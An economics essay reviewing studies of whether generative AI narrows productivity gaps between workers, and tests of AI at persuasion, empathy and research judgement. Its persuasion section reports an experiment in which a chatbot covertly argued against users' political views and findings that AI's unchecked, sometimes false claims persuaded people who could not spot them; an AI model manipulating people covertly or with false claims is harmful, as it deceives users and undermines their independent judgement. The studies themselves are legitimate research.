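In a post on Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith predicted a change in society that he called the "Revenge of the Normies". He based the prediction on five studies published in 2023, including those on support agents, professional writers and law students. The other two covered programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, and people writing short stories. In all five, weaker or less experienced people gained most.

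Smith's explanation is that older information technology rewarded the minority of people who were good at long stretches of exact reasoning, which computer programming required. Generative AI does much of that reasoning itself, a change Smith compares to replacing a shovel with a steam shovel. He expects cheap solar power and better batteries to have a similar effect by giving more people powerful tools, since a mathematical genius is not much better than anyone else at driving a digger.

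He called the idea speculative and noted that income could still shift towards the owners of computing hardware. He wrote that he knew of no study in which more talented people used generative AI more effectively. But the studies he relied on mostly gave people a task someone else had defined. A weak support agent, for example, doesn't have to work out what to ask the assistant, because the customer has already supplied the problem.

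### When people chose their own problems

Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, and the rest a standard business guide. Over five months, the adviser made no significant difference on average to revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost 8% to 10%. At those rates, a shop that took in 50% more than a weaker one would end up taking in about 90% more.

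Both groups got similar advice. The economist Alex Imas writes in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that the weaker owners asked about harder, more open-ended problems, where the advice was less useful. The skill of choosing what to ask about resembles what Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgement, the ability to notice what could be improved. In Kenya, owners who lacked this skill seem to have done worse with the adviser than they would have with a printed guide. But the weaker owners may have asked about harder problems because their businesses were in trouble, in which case the result depends less on their ability than it appears to.

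Roldan (2024) found that the better debaters in a university debating competition gained more from AI. Debaters are given the motion, but they have to judge which of many plausible arguments will survive a rebuttal.

Researchers have run many trials on programmers, but the results agree less than those for other workers. Cui and colleagues combined three trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained more. But the share of their code builds that succeeded fell by about 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra output may have been trial and error. In Google's internal trial, by Paradis and colleagues (2024), AI cut the time per task by 21%, and experienced developers gained more. The systematic review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) cites five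 studies in which junior developers benefited more. For senior developers, it reports results ranging from losses to gains that juniors did not share.

A METR trial may explain some of the losses. Becker and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The sample is tiny, and coding tools have improved a great deal since. But even these experts misjudged whether AI was helping them, a mistake that Benzell and Myers's model leaves out.

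### Trials with newer models

Trials inside firms include only people the firm judged good enough to hire, so they leave out most of the variation in ability. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, avoided this by recruiting 1,174 Argentine adults from survey panels in late 2025. About 44% had at most a high-school diploma or had finished only the early part of a further course, and the rest had finished at least half of a university or technical programme.

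Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, along with a report containing text, a table and a chart. They had to work out the cause, propose a solution and write a reply. Some, chosen at random, could use GPT-4.1 in a chat window. The results table gives average scores in standard deviations, relative to the average of the less educated group without AI.

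| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 |

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people, and less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. GPT-5-mini, a language model, graded the replies and could have favoured AI-written prose, but two economics students who marked a tenth of the replies by hand gave similar scores. The true gains may be larger than measured, because about 13% of the people assigned to work without AI appear to have used it anyway.

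The trial also made AI easy to use by giving participants a short tutorial and loading the report into the assistant, so nobody had to decide what to show it. In the chat logs, more educated participants still wrote more detailed prompts and organised the work better, which is probably why a small gap remained between the education groups. Everyone then answered follow-up questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did 0.17 standard deviations better than less educated people who had not, but 0.20 worse than more educated people who had used it.

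Weaker workers also gained more in a recent trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that customer-service agents with low customer ratings improved most after getting an AI tool. They also used it more, with usage at 39.3% in the lowest-rated fifth of agents and 18.3% in the highest-rated fifth. The top agents may have been right to use it less, since the best agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues lost some quality when they had an assistant.

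AI can also change how much workers need one another. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas) summarises a trial with 776 Procter & Gamble employees, in which AI improved the product ideas of both individuals and teams and narrowed the difference between the ideas of technical and commercial staff. In Deming's model, this kind of convergence lowers the return to social skill in working with colleagues. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 2,234 people make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The teams with AI made 50% more ads per worker and wrote better text, though in an earlier version of the study, pairs of people made better images.

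These trials are a poor guide to the effects of better AI, as Benzell and Myers warn. Even GPT-4.1, the model used in the Argentine trial, was well behind the best models by late 2026. Once AI is better than everyone at a task, differences between workers would have to come from how they use the AI.

### Who works well with AI

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) examined whether using AI well is a separate skill by analysing 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and then others with one of two AI models. People working alone got 55.5% right, while OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B alone got 39%. People's scores rose by about 24 percentage points with help from GPT-4o and about 16 with help from Llama, so they benefited even from the model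 that scored lower than they did.

AI roughly halved the advantage of being good at the questions. In Riedl and Weidmann's estimates, a person one unit better than another at working alone has 2.7 times the other's odds of a correct answer without AI, and 1.6 times with it. If the weaker person has a 50% chance in both cases, the stronger one has a 73% chance alone and a 61% chance with AI. Riedl and Weidmann also report that the variance of ability shrinks by 59%, which means the standard deviation falls by about 35%.

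Participants who did better without AI also tended to do better with it, with a correlation of only 0.34. However, most participants answered only three questions without AI, which is a rough test of ability. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64. At that level, ability without AI accounts for about 41% of the variance in ability with AI, so much of what makes someone good with AI may be ordinary reasoning ability.

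Some of the AI skill that solo ability doesn't explain seems to be social. Riedl and Weidmann had language models score people's messages for perspective-taking, which here means working out what the AI knows and tailoring the request to it. People who did more of this did better with AI but had no clear advantage working alone. Individuals also got better responses on the questions where they did more of it. As Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge, this does not prove that perspective-taking caused the better answers. The score is based on people's prompts, so it may just reflect practice at writing them. The link is also modest. Perspective-taking had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of AI skill that solo ability doesn't explain, which amounts to about 5% of the differences in that part.

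Skill with AI helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right. Riedl and Weidmann expect the skill to become more valuable as models improve, especially for people who do many different kinds of work. But on a single well-defined task, it could lose its value, because nobody needs much skill to copy an answer that is always correct.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found an even weaker role for conventional ability. They had 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, spend three days studying how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group did better on the final exam on average, but neither grades nor earlier knowledge predicted who gained. The students who gained were good at prompting AI and checking its answers, while those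 least skilled at this gained little or did worse. A simple map of which topics to study, and in what order, reduced the spread of results. The finding needs some caution because students rated their own AI skills in a survey. The subject was also AI itself, so students who were comfortable with ChatGPT may have found the material easier.

Leading a group of AI agents may use the same abilities as leading people. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, had 249 people each lead six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI followers. Each team had to solve a puzzle, such as why a machine had broken down, using clues split among its members. The leader had to draw out the clues, manage the time and settle on an answer. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those one standard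 deviation below solved 10%. The correlation between a leader's results with people and with AI was 0.81 after correcting for noise.

The best leaders of both kinds of team did well on tests of reasoning, economic decision-making and reading emotions. Age, gender, ethnicity and education did not predict success. Good leaders asked more questions and went back and forth with their teams more, but the number of words they used made no difference. A positive tone went with better results from people but not from AI. Skill at reading emotions had a correlation of 0.37 with success in leading AI, and 0.24 after accounting for reasoning ability. This skill did not predict success in the Essex experiment, perhaps because those managers had less need to draw information out of their teams.

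Weidmann and colleagues built the AI followers to stand in for human ones, because they wanted a cheap test of leadership. The agents held private clues and waited for someone to ask. An office worker who hands a report to an AI agent must instead judge whether the finished report is right, and for that, knowledge of the subject probably matters more than leadership skill. Beane and colleagues (2025) describe three strengths of programmers who use AI well, all of which take years of practice: they read code quickly, know when to distrust it and can judge how its parts should fit together.

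### Who gets the chance to become good at it

The economist Glenn Loury (2026), writing in UnHerd, thinks AI's effect on the link between intelligence and pay depends less on the technology than on who learns to use it. AI could work like eyeglasses, which let people with poor sight do most jobs without giving anyone exceptional sight. Or it could help the most able pull further ahead, as recordings and broadcasting let a slightly better singer reach millions more listeners.

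Loury thinks the deciding skill is knowing when to rely on AI and when to question it. A junior analyst can use AI to generate a polished financial report in seconds and may accept it as is, while a more experienced one will check the assumptions and sometimes reject the report. This judgement takes practice and good teaching, and children from stable, well-connected families get more of both. He therefore expects AI to widen inequality over the next few years, before wider use begins to narrow it.

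Studies of who chooses to use AI support him. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 18,000 Danish workers to their tax records and found that those who adopted ChatGPT were earning more even before it existed. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to use it for work. Among 595 Norwegian business students, Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) found that women were more likely to regard using AI as cheating and less likely to persist after a poor first answer. Once they accounted for these attitudes, the gap in use between men and women disappeared. So willingness to experiment matters as well as ability, and people may hold back for reasons unrelated to how well they would do with AI.

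The trials suggest that an employer can remove much of this disadvantage. At Alibaba, the weakest agents used AI more than the strongest. In Argentina, a short tutorial and a chat window beside the task were enough for people with little education to nearly catch up. But neither trial required much of the judgement Loury has in mind. The consultants' introduction to prompting also did not keep them from being misled by a misleading case.

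### Why equal output need not mean equal pay

Suppose a support centre's weak agents each resolve two issues an hour and its strong agents each resolve three. An AI assistant raises the weak agents' output by 34%, to 2.68, and does nothing for the strong ones. The strong agents' advantage falls from 50% to 12%, and if the centre pays per issue, the pay gap falls by the same amount.

But the centre can now resolve 56.8 issues an hour, and customers may still bring only 50. If so, it could dismiss two weak agents and still handle every issue. Pay would become more equal among the agents who stay, but the two who were dismissed would lose theirs. If the assistant later handles easy calls by itself, more of the weak agents will lose their jobs. Trials that measure workers' output with a tool cannot detect these job losses, because nobody in the trial decides how many workers the firm needs.

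The economist Guy Lichtinger makes a related objection in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*. Trials give everyone the same task, whereas people of different ability usually do different work. In a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos and a partner looks after clients. If both draft the same memo with AI, the associate's performance will probably improve more. But memos are most of the associate's job and little of the partner's, so the associate could lose the job to the same tool that saves the partner some money. Gaps between occupations could also widen if AI makes well-paid office workers much more productive and does little for cleaners or carers.

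Compression could also reduce inequality more than the trials show. As in Autor and Thompson's theory, AI that makes a specialist's work easier lets more people compete for it, which lowers the specialist's pay. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, build this effect into a model of the American labour market. They treat AI as lowering the skill a task requires, and cite the early trials as a reason. In their middle scenario, the ratio between high and low wages falls by 24%, or by 15% if less skilled workers are slower to adopt AI. That projection depends on the gains from trials carrying over to jobs where tasks are messier and nobody has set up the tool.

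The trials also tend to be short, and many of them limit how well anyone can do. On a multiple-choice test, a person who already gets 90% right can gain at most ten points, so some narrowing of the gap between stronger and weaker workers is inevitable. A good lawyer or salesperson has no such limit and may use the time AI saves to take on harder cases. Short trials also miss the trust that workers build with clients over years, which could make the stronger worker's advantage larger or smaller.

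A short trial can also miss what workers fail to learn. Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with AI. AI saved only about two minutes, and on a quiz afterwards the engineers who had used it scored 50%, compared with 67% for the others. Those who handed the work over to AI scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things learned about as much as people without it. Cruces and colleagues found a similar division in Argentina. People who relied heavily on AI wrote good replies to the boss whether or not they put in much effort, so an employer who saw only the replies could not have told who had worked at the problem. In the follow-up without AI, only the heavy users who had also worked at the problem did markedly better.

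## Tests of AI at persuasion, empathy and judgement

Forecasts that AI will raise the pay for social skill or judgement usually assume that AI will stay bad at them. If a chatbot can win over a donor or comfort a patient as well as a person can, it could lower the pay for those skills too. Several teams have compared AI with skilled people at persuading, showing empathy and choosing between research ideas. In written exchanges, AI beat expert persuaders, and readers often found it more sympathetic than doctors or counsellors. Its results on judgement are mixed.

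### Skills that come from experience

In *The Skill Content of AI* (2026), the economist Michael Wong gives the strongest argument for the assumption. AI learns from records such as documents, code and transcripts. A nurse who has sat with many frightened patients learns to see fear in someone's posture before the patient speaks, but her notes record only what she did about it. More computing power can't make up for data that nobody recorded. Wong uses "first-personal" for skill that comes from experience, like the nurse's, and "distributional" for ordinary cognitive skill that can be learned from records.

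In Wong's model every task uses both, and AI has no experience-based skill at any price of computing. What AI can do then depends on whether cognitive skill (D) can make up for missing experience (H). On some tasks it can't, and with equal weights a simple version is

output = 2 / (1/D + 1/H)

On others it can, and the equivalent is

output = (½√D + ½√H)²

A person with D = 1 and H = 1 produces 1 on either task. An AI with D = 9 and H = 0 produces nothing on the first task and 2.25 on the second. Raising its D to 900 increases its output on the second task to 225 but leaves its output on the first at zero. Wong's example of the first kind of task is telling a patient about a cancer diagnosis, which takes medical knowledge and an ability to read the patient. His example of the second is customer service, because a customer who gets the right answer needs little empathy.

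As computing gets cheaper, AI takes over every task of the second kind. Those services become cheap, and people spend a growing share of their money on tasks that only humans can do. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described the same effect in live performance in 1966. A string quartet needs as many players as ever, so its tickets become more expensive relative to factory goods. In Wong's model, this effect raises pay for experience-based skill. Pay for cognitive skill dips while AI takes over routine cognitive work, then recovers, because the doctor who breaks the news still has to know medicine.

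In Wong's model, experience-based skill ends up better paid than ordinary cognitive skill only if the tasks left to humans depend on it heavily enough and buyers do not readily switch from human services to cheap AI ones. Wong doesn't predict the size of the gap, which depends on how much work stays human. Even where experience-based skill overtakes cognitive skill, cognitive skill still pays more than it did before AI in Wong's main simulation, so the model does not predict a collapse in the return to intelligence.

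### What exposure scores leave out

Wong also asks whether standard measures of AI exposure account for dealing with people. He built a relational index for 746 American occupations by averaging O*NET's importance ratings for ten items: caring for others, building relationships, coaching, resolving conflicts, working with the public, social perceptiveness, service orientation, instructing, persuasion and negotiation. He compared it with exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues (2023) and by Felten and colleagues (2021), who published one score for AI in general and one for language models.

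| Exposure score | Correlation with the relational index | Link after controlling for cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Felten and colleagues, general | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Felten and colleagues, language models | 0.54 | 0.22 |

The last column is a regression coefficient in standard deviations, which would equal the correlation without the control. Jobs that involve more dealing with people have higher exposure scores because professional jobs tend to involve both hard thinking and a lot of human contact, and the scores mostly measure the thinking. Among jobs of equal cognitive complexity, the amount of human contact makes little difference to the score. Registered nurses and paralegals are both in the more exposed half, although a nurse's work depends far more on dealing with people.

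The remaining link is sensitive to the choice of control. Using nine cognitive items instead of fourteen raises the first coefficient from 0.05 to about 0.15. Frey and Osborne's older score has a correlation of −0.58 with the index because they assumed that social intelligence was hard to automate and built that into the formula. Forecasters who use either type of score are partly relying on its designers' assumptions. These correlations don't show whether AI is bad at the ten items.

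Wong's evidence that AI is bad at persuasion, empathy and judgement is weak. He cites the misleading business case in the Boston Consulting Group trial, where consultants with GPT-4 did worse than those without, as a task that needed context a language model cannot reconstruct. But the details that changed the answer were in written interview notes, which a better model could read. He also cites IKEA, whose chatbot was resolving about 47% of customer enquiries within two years. IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants. That fits the theory, but one firm's response to the chatbots of the early 2020s doesn't show what AI can't learn.

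A more basic objection is that AI may not need the nurse's experience if it has enough records of what nurses did and how patients responded. Wong assumes in his model that this can't happen for tasks of the first kind, so the assumption needs testing one skill at a time. Persuasion, one of the ten items in his index, is the skill researchers have tested most thoroughly.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Their partner was either an AI model or a person, and nobody told them which.

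The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of these, 43 came back after eight hours of coaching, during which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows the change in agreement compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

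| Human persuaders | Points gained by the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Across the first two experiments, no individual persuader had a larger estimated effect than the AI's average. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants.

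AI seems to have won by writing more. The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, whether or not the claims were accurate. People could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

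The AI persuaded people as a very fast researcher would, by supplying facts quickly. This is bad news for people who are paid for that ability, but it doesn't show that AI is charming. Human persuaders' conversations were no more persuasive when they relied mainly on charm, through stories, shared values or careful listening, than when they relied on facts.

Typing speed probably limited the humans more in this test than it would in a real job. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, while most people speak at around 150, so canvassers can normally deliver far more information than they could here. But AI systems can talk too, and even if they only matched the canvassers' performance, the canvassers, who were paid £140 an hour, would still cost much more.

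In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence. A median of ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months later.

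### Getting people to listen

Participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who had not. They built a chatbot for everyday use and gave it to 3,160 American voters. After four weeks of ordinary use, some people's chatbots began arguing against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

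Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved opinion in a comparison group by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on the policy, these effects would have made a difference of roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the app. Passing mentions also had little effect, since people likely to have more of these conversations were not more persuaded. People given the persuasive version rated the chatbot as more biased than others did and were less willing to recommend it.

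For people who sell or raise money, getting someone to listen is often the harder part of the job, and the experiments with debaters and canvassers did not test this. AI could therefore lower the price of good arguments while people who can get a meeting still earn extra pay. That extra pay would go to people with contacts and a good reputation as well as to people with social skill, and the two groups would be hard to separate in wage data.

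### Empathy in medicine and counselling

Most of Wong's examples of experience-based skill involve noticing how someone feels, so empathy is a more direct test of his argument than persuasion. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum* (2023), Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 questions that doctors had answered on Reddit. Health professionals who did not know who wrote each answer preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of evaluations. They rated 45% of its answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'.

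The doctors were volunteers answering strangers in their spare time, and their answers averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. As with persuasion, part of ChatGPT's advantage may be that it can easily write longer answers. The doctors' short replies are also weak evidence of how they treat patients in person.

Crisis-line counsellors are a better comparison, because responding with compassion is their job. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, had 556 people read descriptions of personal experiences and compare replies from AI and trained crisis responders. Participants rated AI's replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which ones came from AI. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that people in the donation experiment rated AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

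Other studies find that AI's messages do have less effect when people believe AI wrote them. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by other people, but that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) gave 6,282 people replies to their own emotional situations. AI wrote all the replies, but some were labelled as written by a human. People found replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. They also rated a reply lower if they suspected that the person had used AI.

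These findings are compatible. Rubin and colleagues measured how much an AI label lowers a reply's ratings, while Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured whether AI replies are still rated above human ones when labelled. The readers also had different stakes. Someone judging a reply to a stranger can treat it as a piece of writing, but someone who has described her own divorce may want to know that somebody cares. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

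The same kind of label makes much less difference to how persuasive an argument is. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages were equally persuasive whether the label named AI or a human expert. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing arguments when they thought the arguments came from AI.

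These studies suggest a narrower version of Wong's claim. People don't much mind getting information or arguments from a machine, and a machine can write a sympathetic message. But people value knowing that a person understood them and cared, which AI can't provide however well it writes. They may not value it enough to pay for it.

### What written tests miss

People mostly use social skills at work in person, but these experiments took place in writing. Someone who types out a problem has already put it into words, which is often the difficult part. Wong's nurse sees that a patient who says "I'm fine" is not fine. The experiments gave neither AI nor the people it was compared with a posture or tone of voice to read, so they can't show whether AI lacks this skill. Hackenburg and colleagues think that presence may matter more in settings such as courtrooms and negotiations, but they also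 cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

The contacts were also short, and mostly between strangers. A family doctor or private banker may know a client for twenty years, and the client's trust rests on what the adviser did long ago. The longest persuasion trial, by Velez and colleagues, gave people the same chatbot for twelve weeks. Their average trust in it rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. The covert arguments moved people who trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but chance could easily explain that difference.

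Responsibility is also missing from the experiment. The canvassers and the AI could both lie or make mistakes without penalty, and the people they talked to could not reliably spot the false claims. Outside an experiment, a fundraiser who misleads donors can lose her job, and her employer can lose its contracts. If customers can't check a persuasive machine's claims, they have a reason to prefer an adviser who is penalised for bad advice, much as clients want an accountant to sign an audit. Such an adviser would be paid for accepting blame rather than for being good with people, so a charming person with no licence or reputation to lose might not benefit.

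Of the ten items in Wong's index, the experiments cover persuasion well but cover instruction and social perceptiveness only in writing. They provide almost no evidence about resolving conflicts, coaching someone over months or physically caring for people. The results are therefore more worrying for workers who mainly write to customers, such as email marketers and chat-based support staff, than for care workers.

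### Judgement with quick feedback

Judgement has no agreed test, so researchers have mostly studied a form of it they know well, choosing what research to do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate coding model did the programming every time, so a tested model could not score well just by writing better code.

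Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one specialised chip. Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, did the same tasks with the same coding model but no AI help in designing experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, which is like reaching in about 17 hours a result that took the expert 40. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

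Since December 2025 the best models' efficiency at reaching a good answer has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. When a model runs a bad experiment, the result comes back within hours and the model can try another. Managers get no such quick correction for much of their judgement. A manager who chooses which product to develop may wait three years to learn whether she was right, and she never learns how the rejected product would have done.

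### Judgement without it

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement where feedback is scarce. Given 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, AI models had to say which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Most of the other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little, though the gap between the models and the humans is clearer.

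Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different research questions. This implies that it chose correctly on only about 4 of the 18 pairs where both answered the same question, when guessing would get about 9 right. Baig and colleagues find some evidence that on such pairs, models give too much weight to how closely each proposal answers the question. A consistent bias like this might be easier to train away than a general lack of judgement.

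A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said the model used little computation and could not search the web. TasteVal, by contrast, gave models up to 120 hours per attempt.

In other fields, too, models are better at planning research than at choosing its subject. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies than the scientist had but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from papers available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched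 the broad directions of each field but fell far behind the researchers on specific approaches.

This pattern fits the distinction that Agrawal and colleagues draw between carrying out an improvement and noticing that one is possible. But TASTE and IdeaTaste, the tests of choosing questions, score a model by how closely it agrees with human researchers, so a model with better ideas than theirs would lose marks. TasteVal, the test on which AI beat the experts, avoids this problem by comparing results. Some of the difference in AI's performance could therefore come from how the tests score judgement rather than from the kind of judgement they measure.

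Judgement at work also includes understanding what someone else wants, which none of the scores here measure. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one user's opinion of one model. If the complaint is common, people who can turn a client's vague wish into precise instructions will keep being paid for it, at least until a developer fixes the fault.

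The disagreement among human researchers in TASTE may matter more for pay than the models' scores. Before the researchers discussed the proposals with one another, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by holding discussions, keeping only strong preferences, and dropping close calls. An employer choosing between two job candidates has no such procedure. If experienced people disagree this often about which ideas are good, a manager will find it hard to tell which candidate has good judgement and to pay extra for it. She may rely on track records instead, which would favour people who already have one over a young analyst with equally good judgement, who would first need a job in which to prove it.

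## Whether buyers will pay for a person

Even if AI learns to do a job as well as a person, some buyers may pay more for the person. A concert-goer may want a live pianist even though a recording has fewer wrong notes, and a patient may want a doctor to explain a diagnosis that software made. If enough buyers feel this way, human traits could keep their price after machines match them. Economists who make this argument also expect buyers to have more money to spend on human work, because AI will make other things cheap. In Wong's model, by contrast, human experience stays valuable because AI can't acquire it.

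### How cheap goods raise the price of human services

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, who either make shirts or give piano lessons. An hour of work produces one shirt or one lesson, so the two cost the same, and people buy equal numbers of each. Then new machines let a shirtmaker produce ten shirts an hour. Because workers can change trades, piano teachers must still earn as much as shirtmakers, so a lesson now costs as much as ten shirts.

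| | Shirtmakers | Teachers | Share of spending on lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After, if people still want one lesson per shirt | 9 | 91 | 91% |
| After, if people readily replace lessons with shirts | 91 | 9 | 9% |

In the middle row, people get 91 shirts and 91 lessons an hour instead of 50 of each. Piano teachers teach no better than before, but they can buy ten times as many shirts. Baumol and Bowen described this effect for string quartets. Economists call it Baumol's cost disease, although it raises the teachers' pay. In the last row, each 1% rise in the price of lessons relative to shirts cuts the number of lessons people buy, relative to shirts, by 2%. A shirt is a poor replacement for a piano lesson, but an AI piano tutor might be a good one.

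Spending also shifts toward services as people grow richer, even if prices don't change. A household that earns $40,000 might spend $30,000 on goods and $10,000 on services. If its income doubles, it might spend $45,000 on goods and $35,000 on services, because it already has enough food and furniture. Services would then rise from 25% to 44% of its spending.

American farming shows both effects. About 40% of the workforce farmed in 1900 and less than 2% does today, although Americans eat more. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri (2021) estimated how much changing prices and rising incomes each contribute to such shifts between sectors. Rising incomes account for over 75%, according to Imas's 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, which builds on their work.

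If income effects are this strong, spending on personal services could grow even if AI cuts the cost of services as fast as the cost of goods. But the past shift was towards services such as schooling and medical care, which only people could provide. The estimate doesn't distinguish buyers who wanted a human teacher from buyers who just wanted to learn. Ordinary households would also have to become richer, and few will have more to spend on piano lessons if most of the gains go to the owners of AI companies.

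### Imas's relational sector

Imas argues that the growing part of the economy will be what he calls the relational sector, in which the human provider is part of what the customer buys. He includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare, hospitality and personal training as well as the arts. In the United States, education, care, hospitality, therapy and some local services already employ nearly 50 million people. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* that Imas told Fortune artists and performers are "red herrings", since people also enjoy dealing with a barista.

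A job can count as relational even if only some of its tasks are. In Patel's interview *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas describes a doctor's job after AI takes over the insurance forms and calls to drug companies. If patients will pay more to have the doctor deliver the diagnosis and support them, Imas counts the whole job as relational.

He expects rising incomes to favour such work because rich households already buy more of it. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. A study by Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods and services.

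Imas assumes that AI can replicate human production, which he calls "a big if". He thinks his argument fits rich countries best, because many poorer ones earn their income by making the standard goods that AI would make cheap. He also told Fortune that workers and institutions can adapt more easily to a gradual shift than to a sudden one.

He does not claim that labour will keep its current share of income. Wages may become a smaller part of the economy while relational work becomes a larger share of jobs. Total pay could still rise. If national income grew from 100 to 300 while labour's share fell from 60% to 30%, total pay would grow from 60 to 90, but most of the growth in income would go to the owners of machines, land and computing power.

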